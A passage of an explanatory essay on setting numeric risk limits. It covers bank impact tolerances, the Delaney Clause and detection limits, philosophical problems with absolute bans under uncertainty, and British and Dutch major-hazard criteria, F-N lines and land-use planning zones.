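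The firm then has to test whether it can meet its limit. Suppose a bank sets a limit of 24 hours for restoring payments, but in an exercise its staff need 40 hours to restore them after a simulated cyber attack. Before any customer has lost access to money, the bank knows it would breach its limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects it to draw up a plan with a timetable and to act promptly. Under a zero-outage policy, the same bank would have learned of the problem only from a real outage, and it would still not have known what length of outage was too long.

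The 24-hour limit is not absolute. If staff suspect that the bank's data are corrupt, restarting on time could do more harm than staying offline. The guidance says that firms should not make the wrong decision in order to stay within a tolerance.

An impact tolerance also doesn't limit how often disruptions happen. A bank whose payments failed for 23 hours every week would stay within a 24-hour tolerance. Under the guidance, firms should ignore the cause and probability of a disruption when they set the tolerance. But they have to stay within it only in "severe but plausible" scenarios, so someone still has to judge which disasters are too unlikely to prepare for. The method suits harms that grow with time, but not a payment to a sanctioned company, which is unlawful as soon as it is sent, or a fatal gas leak, which has no tolerable duration.

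Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances. A year later, the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reported good progress. Firms had invested in protected back-ups and standby data centres, and many had tested their suppliers more rigorously. But many would still find it a "complex challenge" to stay within tolerance in some scenarios, above all a severe cyber attack or a major failure at a supplier. So even after the deadline, many firms could not be sure of meeting this limit either. With these tolerances, unlike the Australian zeros, firms and regulators could identify the scenarios that would cause a breach and spend money on preparing for them.

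That depends on honest tests. In *Operational resilience*, Ziaullah (2025), who heads the FCA's work on technology and cyber resilience, wrote that the most resilient firms set themselves exercises so demanding that they might fail. In January 2026, Gerken and Wallis (2026), in *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, told the chief executives of banks and building societies to improve their testing. Some firms had assured the FCA that they could recover from any scenario, which is zero tolerance in another form. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes insights and observations in relation to operational resilience* (2026), they gave no evidence of having tested this claim against sufficiently severe scenarios. Boards had to approve these assessments, and Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026) reports that the FCA questioned whether directors had enough assurance to do so.

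## When a limit of zero can be enforced and when it forbids everything

The Australian firms could not stay within a limit of zero breaches because many breaches are accidents. American courts have enforced a limit of zero in food law, even against regulators who wanted an exception. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, forbids the government to approve any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Similar clauses cover colourings and animal drugs.

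### A ban that follows from a finding

The clause grew out of a dispute over Aramite, a pesticide that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed in food in small quantities although it was a known carcinogen. Congressman Delaney complained that this had opened the door to carcinogens and wanted it "slammed shut and locked". According to the history in the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), scientists had told Congress that they could not determine a safe level for any carcinogen.

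The only scientific judgement officials make under the clause is whether the additive caused cancer in an appropriate test. If it did, they must refuse approval, however small the dose or the consumer's risk of cancer, and however useful the additive. This limit of zero is workable because officials can fully comply with it by refusing applications. They could not have complied with a ban on all cancer risk from food, because some ordinary foods also contain carcinogens.

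The rule is also easier for outsiders to enforce. Campaigners who want an additive withdrawn only need to point to the test result and the approval, not win an argument about how large the risk is.

### Detection limits as hidden tolerances

In 1958 chemists could detect a substance in food only at 50 parts per million or above, according to Merrill, a law professor writing in the late 1970s. A ban on any detectable amount was then in effect a tolerance of 50 parts per million. By the late 1970s chemists could detect parts per trillion. One part per trillion is 50 million times smaller than the 1958 limit, so the same ban had become far stricter without a change of wording.

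A limit of zero is physically impossible to meet if it means that not one molecule may be present. The FDA once moved to withdraw approval for drinks bottles made with acrylonitrile, a chemical that can leach out of plastic. The manufacturers argued that a better process would leave too little in the drink to detect, but the FDA's commissioner was not persuaded. In 1979 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit told the agency to reconsider and said it could disregard negligible amounts. The court later pointed out that a little of any bottle will always pass into its contents. The Delaney Clause was not at issue because nobody in the case had suggested that acrylonitrile caused cancer.

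In 1962 Congress made an exemption allowing carcinogenic drugs such as DES in animal feed, provided that an FDA-approved test found no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. Representative Leonor Sullivan objected that new tests often detect what older ones missed. The government had already spent $10 million removing chickens from the market after residues of a supposedly safe drug turned up in their skin. Her amendment to delete the exemption failed.

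For each drug, the FDA then calculated the concentration that would pose no significant risk of cancer. It classed anything lower as "no residue", even if its own test had detected it. The Justice Department rejected that practice in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995). It concluded that the FDA could consider risk when choosing a test and did not have to adopt the most sensitive one, but could not treat a detected residue as none. In a footnote, it acknowledged that a test able to detect residues only down to the no-significant-risk level might have practically the same effect as ignoring residues below that level.

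A zero limit on a detectable substance should therefore specify the test and who may change it. Otherwise the limit will become stricter whenever a laboratory buys a more sensitive instrument, or stay loose because an official prefers an old one.

### The attempt to exempt trivial risks

In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists, using cautious assumptions, had estimated that a person's lifetime risk of cancer was at most 1 in 19 billion from the orange dye and 1 in 9 million from the red one. The FDA argued that it could ignore any lifetime risk below one in a million, a threshold also used in other safety regulation.

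If 240 million people all faced the worst-case risk from the red dye, about 27 of them would get cancer from it over their lifetimes. For the orange dye, the expected number is about 0.01. At the FDA's proposed cutoff it would be 240, which is not obviously negligible for a country even though the risk to each person is tiny.

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks from the dyes were trivial, but ruled "with some reluctance" that the clause had no exception for them. The court also rejected the FDA's argument that a dye with a trivial risk to people did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, because the agency would be reasoning backwards from the result it wanted.

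The judges saw that the rule could make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to a poisonous but non-carcinogenic dye with a risk of 1 in 10 million. But they also thought Congress had understandable reasons for an absolute rule. The public was frightened of cancer, legislators saw little value in colourings, and Congress could change the law if it proved mistaken. The second reason is the most useful for anyone setting a limit of zero elsewhere, because banning something people can easily do without does little harm even if the danger turns out to be small.

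Pesticides were harder to give up. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed some carcinogenic pesticides on raw crops up to a set concentration. Processed food could contain residues up to the same limit, but if processing raised them above it, they counted as food additives and the Delaney Clause applied. If the limit on grapes were 10 parts per million, raisins with 9 would be lawful and raisins with 12 would not, regardless of the difference in cancer risk. A National Academy of Sciences study suggested that the rule could ban some pesticides while permitting more dangerous ones.

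In 1988 the EPA announced that it would tolerate such residues where the cancer risk was negligible. Petitioners challenged its refusal to withdraw approval for four pesticides, and in 1992 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the agency. The judges acknowledged the criticisms of the clause but held that only Congress could change it. The decision also threatened uses on raw crops, because another EPA policy required the agency to cancel the raw-food limit for any pesticide that could not get a limit for processed food, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. A state official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that benomyl, one of the four, was used on about 40 processed crops in California. The state's farm bureau, however, thought growers could probably find alternatives to all four.

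In 1996 Congress exempted residues of pesticides, which much of farming relied on, from the clause and its limit of zero. The clause still applies to other additives. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, the 1996 act set a single safety standard for pesticide residues on raw and processed food. Cross, in *The Consequences of Consensus*, called the new standard for decisions perhaps the most significant part of the act.

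### Red No. 3

The FDA applied the clause again in January 2025, when it revoked approval for Red No. 3, a colouring in food and medicines. In its order in the Federal Register (2025), the FDA concluded that the dye meets the ordinary safety standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm. High doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats, through a hormonal mechanism to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. Mice, gerbils, dogs and female rats did not develop them. The FDA reported that a dose with no effect on rats was 210 times the highest human intake, but the two doses it gives, 35.8 and 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, imply a ratio of about 143.

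None of this affected the decision, because the dye had caused cancer in an animal and the FDA therefore had to revoke the approval "as a matter of law". The ban takes effect for food in January 2027 and for medicines a year later.

But the FDA had accepted the rat evidence by 1990, when it stopped allowing the dye in cosmetics. It kept the approval for food for another 35 years and revoked it after campaigners petitioned. Even when a rule leaves officials no discretion, somebody has to make them apply it on time. This limit of zero is enforceable, because officials can obey it and outsiders can check that they have, but on the FDA's own evidence, removing Red No. 3 will probably prevent few cancers or none.

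### A ban on any chance of harm

The FDA could establish that a dye had caused tumours, but often nobody can tell in advance whether an act will cause the forbidden harm. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises this problem for moral theories that forbid some kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, whatever the consequences. It asks what such a theory requires when an act only might be of the forbidden kind.

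Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three ways to apply a ban on causing a harm to acts that might cause it. The ban could cover any probability above zero, but it would then forbid nearly everything, including driving a friend to the airport, which might kill a pedestrian. It could cover only acts that are certain to cause the harm, but it would then almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. Or it could forbid only acts whose probability of causing the harm is above a chosen cutoff.

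A cutoff can seem arbitrary, since it is hard to say why 10 per cent is right and 9 per cent wrong. Jackson and Smith's main objection concerns acts in combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents their example, in which two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. The marksman's moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a danger by accident, and the marksman does not know whether the skiers are acting deliberately.

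Suppose the cutoff is 10 per cent, and each skier independently has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier alone is permissible, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden. Applying the cutoff to each shot separately would permit two bullets but forbid a single bullet that would kill both skiers, which seems absurd.

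A limit on the risk of each project does not cap a company's total risk. Suppose a board rejects any project with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident, and its managers approve fifty independent projects at 0.9 in 1,000 each. Every approval complies with the rule, but the chance of at least one fatal accident across all fifty is 4.4 per cent, 44 times the cutoff.

### Replies to the argument

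One reply is to forbid only intentional harm. A pilot who bombs a military target may know that civilians could die but not intend their deaths. People usually know their own intentions, though Jackson and Smith doubted that anyone can be completely certain of them. Huemer's more serious objection is that someone can intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent, so applying the rule again depends on a probability. The reply works better in a bank, where an employee who knows that a customer is under sanctions can be certain that sending the money is forbidden.

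Another reply applies the cutoff to a whole series of acts, so the marksman may shoot one skier but not both. Huemer tests this on criminal trials by supposing that the total chance of punishing an innocent person must stay below 10 per cent, and that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 10,000. The courts would have to stop convicting after about 1,050 convictions. It is also unclear whose acts should count. If each juror has a separate allowance, a juror who has convicted on weaker evidence before would need stronger evidence the next time.

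These problems are serious for a moral theory meant to be absolute, but less so for a company. A board can choose whose acts to count, set a total allowable risk for the year and divide it among projects. It can set that total high enough for the business to operate, but it has then adopted a numeric tolerance.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch proposed applying the cutoff to each possible victim. On their view, shooting both skiers would be permissible because neither faces more than a 6 per cent chance of being killed while innocent. Huemer replies with the example of a soldier who could end a war by any of several attacks. One has a 10.1 per cent chance of killing a single innocent person. Another destroys one of ten cities, chosen at random, and certainly kills a million people. With a cutoff of 10 per cent per person, the first attack is forbidden and the second may be allowed, because each inhabitant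 of the ten cities has a 10 per cent chance of dying. A limit on the risk to each person therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the number killed together. For extinction, each person's chance of dying in the event is the same as the chance of the event itself.

Other philosophers replace the absolute ban with a very large weight. If saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 points and killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000, nobody may knowingly kill an innocent person to save others, but a risk of up to 10 per cent of doing so can be acceptable if enough lives are at stake. Huemer favours finite weights that a large enough benefit could always outweigh. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, defends absolutism, arguing that almost all absolutist theories can handle risk plausibly with the right tools from decision theory. One version he developed gives the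 ban absolute priority but ignores very small probabilities.

Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally. It is an especially poor policy for catastrophes, whose probabilities may all be small. An analyst who ignores anything below 1 in 5,000 would consider a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance, but would ignore it if it were split into ten equally likely causes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

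Sven Ove Hansson would instead accept a risk to a person if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits that person. This explains why people tolerate one another's driving. But Lee-Stronach objects that Hansson does not explain what it means for a risk to belong to such a system, so an inspector could not use the test to decide whether a plant must close.

### Converting the zero

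Most of the replies that allow ordinary life to continue depend on a numerical cutoff, total or weight. The main exception is the ban on intentional harm, which works where people can know what they are doing. A board that wants zero catastrophes therefore has to ban particular acts or set a maximum probability, as does anyone who draws a "red line" for AI around an outcome.

The chemical company that accepts no release of gas beyond its fence could forbid staff to fill the tank while an alarm is disconnected. Staff can obey that rule every time, but the rule would not prevent a leak from a failed weld. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the board needs an estimate of how often such failures happen and a maximum acceptable frequency. If nobody can produce a credible estimate, the company can still forbid a broader act, such as storing the gas at all, but it then loses the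 benefits of storing it.

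## How major-hazard regulators choose a tolerable number

British regulators have published maximum frequencies for fatal accidents since 1988. The idea came from Sir Frank Layfield's public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station. In 1986 he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risks to workers and the public. HSE published them in 1988 and revised the text after a second inquiry, by Michael Barnes, into a station at Hinkley Point. In the revised edition, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), HSE wrote that some experts had thought the public wanted to hear only that there was no risk. It replied that there is no such thing as "nil risk", and that the people who bear a risk should have a say in whether it is tolerable.

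HSE later extended the approach to all the hazards it regulates, in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). According to its guidance, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses reactors, still makes the tolerability of risk central to its framework.

### Three regions

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It rules out an activity in the unacceptable region, whatever the benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow it. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is so small that HSE does not usually ask for more safeguards. Between them is the tolerable region, where an activity may go ahead only if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Calling a risk "tolerable" rather than "acceptable" means that people will live with it to gain some benefit, provided that someone keeps it under review and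 reduces it where possible.

For individual risk, the yearly chance that the hazard kills a particular person, HSE suggests these boundaries:

- Above 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk is unacceptable for any large group of workers.
- Above 1 in 10,000 a year, it is unacceptable for a member of the public.
- Below 1 in a million a year, it is broadly acceptable for both.

The upper limits protect each person regardless of how much others would gain. A plant that exposed one neighbour to a 1 in 5,000 chance of death per year would exceed the public limit even if it supplied cheap electricity to a million homes. Regulators give more weight to costs and benefits when the risk is below the upper limits.

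Analysts usually calculate individual risk for a hypothetical person, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest a nuclear site. This prevents an employer from meeting the limit by replacing workers so often that none spends long near the hazard.

### Where the individual figures came from

HSE based its limit for workers on the risks in the most dangerous jobs, not on a theory of how much risk is right. It concluded that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. The limit therefore reflects the risk that people in dangerous jobs already put up with, which is weak evidence that they should have to put up with it.

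HSE judged that the maximum should be at least ten times lower for the public, but gave no calculation for the factor of ten. It noted that the resulting limit happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the yearly risk of electrocution at home, a risk that does not worry most people or change how they behave.

Barnes proposed stricter limits, including 1 in 100,000 for members of the public. HSE took this as a judgement about Hinkley Point and kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general. But it adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because they could broadly achieve it. Barnes also proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to a plant's workers. HSE thought this more suitable as a check for managers, since a company could lower the average by counting office staff.

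By 2001 the upper limits were well above the risks in most workplaces. The annual death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing). These are industry averages, so some groups faced higher risks, but HSE acknowledged that its limits "rarely bite". Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, calculates that someone would have to make 116 hang-gliding flights in a year to reach a risk of 1 in 1,000. He reports that companies often set limits for new designs that are up to ten times stricter. HSE calls its figures guidelines, to be read with common sense.

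### Accidents that kill many people

As Huemer's example of the ten cities showed, a limit on individual risk does not restrict how many people can die in one accident. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe an accident that would kill the six operators and four maintenance technicians on duty. The plant employs 30 operators in shifts but only eight technicians, so each technician is more likely than each operator to be present. If the accident's frequency were 1 in 10,000 a year, each technician's annual risk would be 1 in 20,000 and each operator's 1 in 50,000. Both are far below the limit for workers, yet the accident would kill ten people.

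Regulators therefore also consider societal risk, the frequency of accidents that kill many people at once. HSE again looked for risks that the country already tolerated. One came from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. After safety improvements, HSE's analysts put the chance of an accident there with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Another was the risk of a tide overtopping the Thames Barrier, which its designers had to keep below 1 in 1,000 a year. In 1992 HSE inferred that 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk people would tolerate for a major accident they could hardly avoid, and that they wanted 1 in 5,000 if possible. It added that people might reasonably demand less risk from something they could choose to do without, such as nuclear power.

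Under HSE's 2001 criterion, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

This figure is only loosely based on the Canvey study. The study's original estimate was for more than 1,500 casualties, a word that can include the injured. An advisory committee on dangerous substances then used the study to set a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents with 500 deaths. In 2001 HSE applied the same frequency to 50 deaths, citing both Canvey and the committee but not explaining why it had cut the number of deaths to a tenth. HSE also warned that the criterion might not be valid for other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

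### The F-N line and its slope

One point is not enough to judge a plant that could have accidents of many sizes. Analysts extend it to a line on an F-N graph, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. The usual formula is

F = k / N^a

where k sets how strict the line is overall and a sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the line is straight and has a slope of −a.

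In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical sites and since withdrawn, HSE assumed a slope of −1 through the 2001 point. This makes k equal to 50 × 1/5,000, so the formula is F = 0.01/N. A line with a slope of −2 through the same point would be F = 0.5/N². The table compares both lines with the Dutch guide, F = 0.001/N².

| Deaths (N or more) | British point, slope −1 | British point, slope −2 | Dutch guide |
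|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 billion |

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A plant exactly on the line would have as many expected deaths a year from accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people as from those that kill 10 to 100, so each death counts equally, however many people die with it. With a slope of −2, the larger accident must be a hundred times rarer, and the larger range may contribute only a tenth as many expected deaths as the smaller. The steeper line reflects an aversion to large accidents, but it can be more lenient on smaller ones. If both lines pass through the 50-death point, the steeper one permits accidents with ten deaths five times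 as often.

The choice of slope can decide whether a plant passes. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of an explosion that kills 60 people and a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of a gas leak that kills 400. Both accidents cause at least 60 deaths, so the F-N curve at 60 deaths shows their combined frequency of about 1 in 14,300, which is within both British lines. At 400 deaths, the curve includes only the leak, at 1 in 50,000. The plant passes there if the line has a slope of −1, which sets the limit at 1 in 40,000, but fails if the slope is −2, which sets it at 1 in 320,000.

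One argument for a steeper slope is that a large accident does harm beyond the deaths. HSE mentioned the disruption and fear after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and the questions a disaster raises about who is accountable. But the advisory committee on dangerous substances chose a slope of −1, with no adjustment for aversion. In its later guidance, HSE said research had cast doubt on building aversion into the formula, and preferred the expected number of deaths a year. That figure is simpler but, as Lewis points out, doesn't show the size of the accidents.

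Companies can also choose their own line. Lewis gives the example of a company that thinks it could not survive if accidents killing ten or more people happened more than once in ten years, or if accidents killing 100 or more happened more than once in 300 years. A line through those points has a slope of about −1.5. The company uses the same method as the regulator, but bases the line on what would ruin it instead of what the public will tolerate.

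### The Dutch figures

The Netherlands chose much lower numbers. For people living near a hazardous site, the Dutch limit on individual risk was 1 in a million a year, which is a hundredth of Britain's maximum for the public and equal to Britain's "broadly acceptable" level. The guide for group risk, the Dutch term for societal risk, was 0.001/N². The British line is 10N times as high, so it permits accidents with ten or more deaths 100 times as often, and accidents with 1,000 or more deaths 10,000 times as often.

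Lewis compared national limits on societal risk and found that they differed by a factor of more than 100. He doubted the merits of the Dutch limit because it was so restrictive. The limits differ less in practice than their formulas do. Dutch authorities could allow a site to exceed the group-risk guide if they justified the decision. British operators must reduce risk below the maximum wherever reasonably practicable, and HSE's advice on new housing near chemical sites uses figures much closer to the Dutch limit. Still, Britain and the Netherlands, two rich countries with similar industries, chose limits that differ by several orders of magnitude for the largest accidents, which suggests that the engineering facts leave regulators a wide choice of limits.

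### Gross disproportion

In the tolerable region, the operator has to keep adding safeguards until the money, time and trouble needed for the next one would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avoid. British courts set this test in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). By contrast, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject any safeguard that cost even slightly more than its benefits.

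HSE's guidance for chemical sites reduces the test to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" To answer the second question in monetary terms, the operator needs a value for preventing a death, which the guidance puts at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. The operator also needs to know how far costs may exceed benefits before the disproportion is gross. The guidance mentions a factor of up to 10, with the highest values for risks close to the intolerable limit. No court has fixed a number, and in 1992 HSE said that neither it nor industry wanted one, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers.

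Suppose an automatic valve would halve the frequency of an accident that kills 50 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 a year. Over 40 years, it would prevent 0.1 expected deaths, worth £165,000. If the valve cost £1 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, assuming no other benefits and no discounting. If the benefit were multiplied by a factor of 10, the company would have to install the valve, because its cost is below £1.65 million.

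HSE expects every site to meet established good practice first, whatever its risk estimates show. This matters because the estimates are rough. In 1988 HSE put the calculated chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor at about 1 in a million a year, but thought the true figure could be up to ten times higher because of human error and other factors it could not then quantify. An operator could bring its estimate below a limit by making optimistic assumptions of that size, but it would find it harder to justify a departure from good practice, such as a missing standard valve.

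### Whether a limit becomes a licence

Under HSE's approach, no employer may exceed the maximum tolerable risk, and the law also requires each employer to reduce risk further where reasonably practicable. The second duty addresses the concern that a published maximum might encourage companies to run risks right up to it. If the maximum is 1 in 10,000, a company whose engineers calculate 1 in 11,000 must still take any reasonably practicable measure to lower the risk. Lewis describes it as a common misconception that a risk in the middle region is already as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

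The answer is legally sound, but it depends on an inspector who can challenge the company's list of possible safeguards and its estimates of their costs. HSE's figures do influence companies' targets. Stanley and colleagues reviewed the targets that companies set for individual accident scenarios and found that some aimed for the broadly acceptable line, partly because they would then have less to prove, while others aimed for a point within the tolerable region. If companies treat any of HSE's figures as permission to stop reducing risk, it is probably the broadly acceptable line, where stopping does little harm.

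ALARP is weaker for accidents that kill many people. Britain had a numeric tolerance for disasters at chemical sites, but HSE's guidance said that its policy was "not to enforce" reductions in purely societal risks, where the number of deaths was too high but no individual's risk was. The guidance asked operators to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and labelled the top region "uncomfortably high" instead of intolerable. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the label changed because of the non-enforcement policy, although they found that industry treats the two terms as equivalent. Most respondents to a 2007 consultation wanted societal risk to count in decisions about safety measures, but the chemical industry warned that strict criteria could put British firms at a disadvantage. By 2018, according to Stanley and colleagues, the government had still not decided how to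 apply societal risk.

In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) told the UK prime minister that nuclear regulators often made costly decisions out of proportion to the risk, and that the government should define the national standard for tolerable risk instead of leaving it to them. The government accepted the review's assessment in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). In a statement to Parliament, a minister promised an expert panel on how the nuclear industry interprets the tolerability framework. The government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

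At the end of September 2026, some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late, as Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. ONR consulted on new safety principles over the summer and expected to publish the final version in December, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). If the legal definition includes a fixed factor, outsiders will find it easier to check whether a company has done enough, but companies will also know exactly when they may stop. That would revive the licence objection, which HSE had relied on judgement to answer.

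## How risk criteria become limits on sites and land use

A council officer deciding whether to allow houses near a chemical plant needs to know whether a particular field is too close. A maximum risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is little help by itself, so regulators use quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents at a site would harm people at each point around it.

### From a list of accidents to a line on a map

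Analysts start by listing ways the site could release something dangerous, such as a burst tank or a broken pipe. They cannot model every leak, so they choose a representative set and give each scenario a yearly frequency, usually from published failure rates for similar equipment. Then they model how far gas would drift, how much heat a fire would give off or how strong a blast would be. HSE, which does these calculations for British planners, uses local weather data and generally allows for the shelter buildings provide.

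HSE's planning calculations cover serious harm as well as death. They estimate the chance that a typical resident receives at least a "dangerous dose", which would severely distress everyone exposed, put some of them in hospital and kill about 1 per cent.

Suppose a plant stores a toxic gas in a tank and loads it into lorries through a hose, and a house stands 400 metres away. The figures below are hypothetical, and the factors in each column are independent.

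| | Tank bursts | Loading hose breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly frequency | 5 in a million | 100 in a million |
| Chance that the wind blows towards the house | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the weather lets enough gas travel that far | 100% | 10% |
| Chance that a resident then receives a dangerous dose | 60% | 60% |
| Contribution to the yearly risk | 0.6 in a million | 1.2 in a million |

The total risk at the house is 1.8 in a million per year. A broken hose releases less gas than a burst tank, and the gas seldom travels 400 metres, but the hose contributes twice as much risk because it fails twenty times as often.

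The analyst repeats the sum for points all around the plant and joins those with equal risk to form lines called risk contours. To draw an F-N curve, the analyst also needs the number of people at each point to calculate how many deaths each scenario would cause in each wind direction.

### British zones

HSE draws contours around most major-hazard sites in Great Britain where the annual chance of receiving a dangerous dose is 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million. These contours are the outer edges of the inner, middle and outer zones, respectively. HSE also sorts proposed developments into four levels of sensitivity, according to how many people would be there and how vulnerable they would be. The zone and the sensitivity level together determine HSE's advice.

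| Level and example | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: factory | Do not advise against | Do not advise against | Do not advise against |
| 2: houses | Advise against | Do not advise against | Do not advise against |
| 3: primary school | Advise against | Advise against | Do not advise against |
| 4: large hospital or football ground | Advise against | Advise against | Advise against |

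At 1.8 in a million, the house in the example is in the middle zone. HSE would not advise against an ordinary house there, but it would advise against a primary school. The council officer can get this answer from an online tool without seeing the failure rates or the gas model.

The contours are much stricter than HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and they measure the risk of a lesser harm than death. HSE assumes that the operator has taken every reasonably practicable precaution, and uses planning as further protection in case those precautions fail.

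The zones affect only new development. HSE tries to stop the number of people at risk from growing, but accepts that Britain has limited land to build on. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reports that HSE's advice takes no account of how many people already live nearby. Ten similar housing estates could therefore each pass, and together put ten times as many people within reach of the same gas cloud as one estate would. Government guidance tells councils to watch for developers who split a large scheme into small applications, but the online tool cannot detect this.

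After the explosions at the Buncefield depot in 2005, HSE added a fixed distance for large petrol depots. Its *Land use planning advice around large scale petrol storage sites* now advises against even ordinary workplaces within 150 metres of the walls around the storage tanks. A study that HSE published on these depots concluded that strict control of the inner zone would make further limits on societal risk unnecessary. But the Buncefield Investigation Board (2008) asked planners to also consider the total population at risk each time they received a new application.

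HSE can only advise. The council decides, and may judge that the need for housing outweighs the risk. In a 1999 case against Tandridge council, the court said councils need not follow HSE's advice but should give it "great weight". A council that intends to override HSE must tell it first. HSE can then ask ministers to take over the decision, but normally does so only in cases of exceptional concern.

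Councils do refuse permission on these grounds. Dartford Borough Council rejected a plan for 96 homes because much of the land was in the inner zone around a GlaxoSmithKline site. The developer took the dispute to the High Court in *Unicoin (Dartford) Ltd v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government*. An outside review in 2000 found that planning appeals had largely upheld HSE's risk policies.

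### The Dutch contour

Dutch authorities have less discretion. They must keep homes, hospitals and other vulnerable buildings outside the contour at which the yearly chance of death is one in a million. For less vulnerable buildings, they only have to take the contour into account. The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 1 January 2024, retained the contour (Post, 2023, *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid*). People with a direct interest can challenge a plan in the administrative courts, which can check whether the homes fall inside the contour.

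The contour can stop a project before anyone applies for a permit. Before deciding whether to go ahead with a plant at Chemelot, a large chemical complex in Limburg, companies estimate whether it would push the one-in-a-million contour over the neighbouring residential area, according to a discussion reported by RIVM (2025), the national institute for public health and the environment.

The 2024 Act made a larger change to group risk. It replaced the group-risk test with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. There, the authority considers whether new buildings need extra protection. It can also designate an area where builders must follow special rules, such as making buildings resistant to fire or blast.

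Attention areas depend much less on probability. Officials at the Dutch infrastructure ministry advised against a general cut-off that would have excluded places with a yearly risk below 1 in 100 million (Ministerie van IenW, 2023). A planner can therefore require stronger windows in a building that an explosion could reach, without first deciding whether the explosion is likely enough to matter.

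Authorities often still consider the old group risk calculation when they decide whether to require protective measures. Den Breejen (2025) questions this practice in *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes*. Nearly a year after the Act took effect, a ministry acknowledged in an invitation published by the government's information service on the Act (IPLO, 2024) that attention areas still raised many questions, including how to decide whether a development is allowed.

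### What binds the operator

Besides the zoning that keeps people away from a hazard, there are rules that limit the hazard itself. A British company needs consent, usually from the local council, to keep more than a set quantity of a dangerous chemical. HSE advises on the application and can propose conditions, such as a ban on storing a particular substance. Keeping more than the consent allows is an offence under the Planning (Hazardous Substances) Act 1990, and an inspector can prove it from a tank gauge or delivery records.

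The consent also gives the company a legal right to hold the full amount. O'Donnell explains that HSE has to assume the company could do so at any time, so it bases the zones on that amount. If a company has consent for 100 tonnes but keeps only 20, its neighbours face building restrictions based on 100. The company has little reason to give up its consent for the other 80 tonnes, since it might want to use it later.

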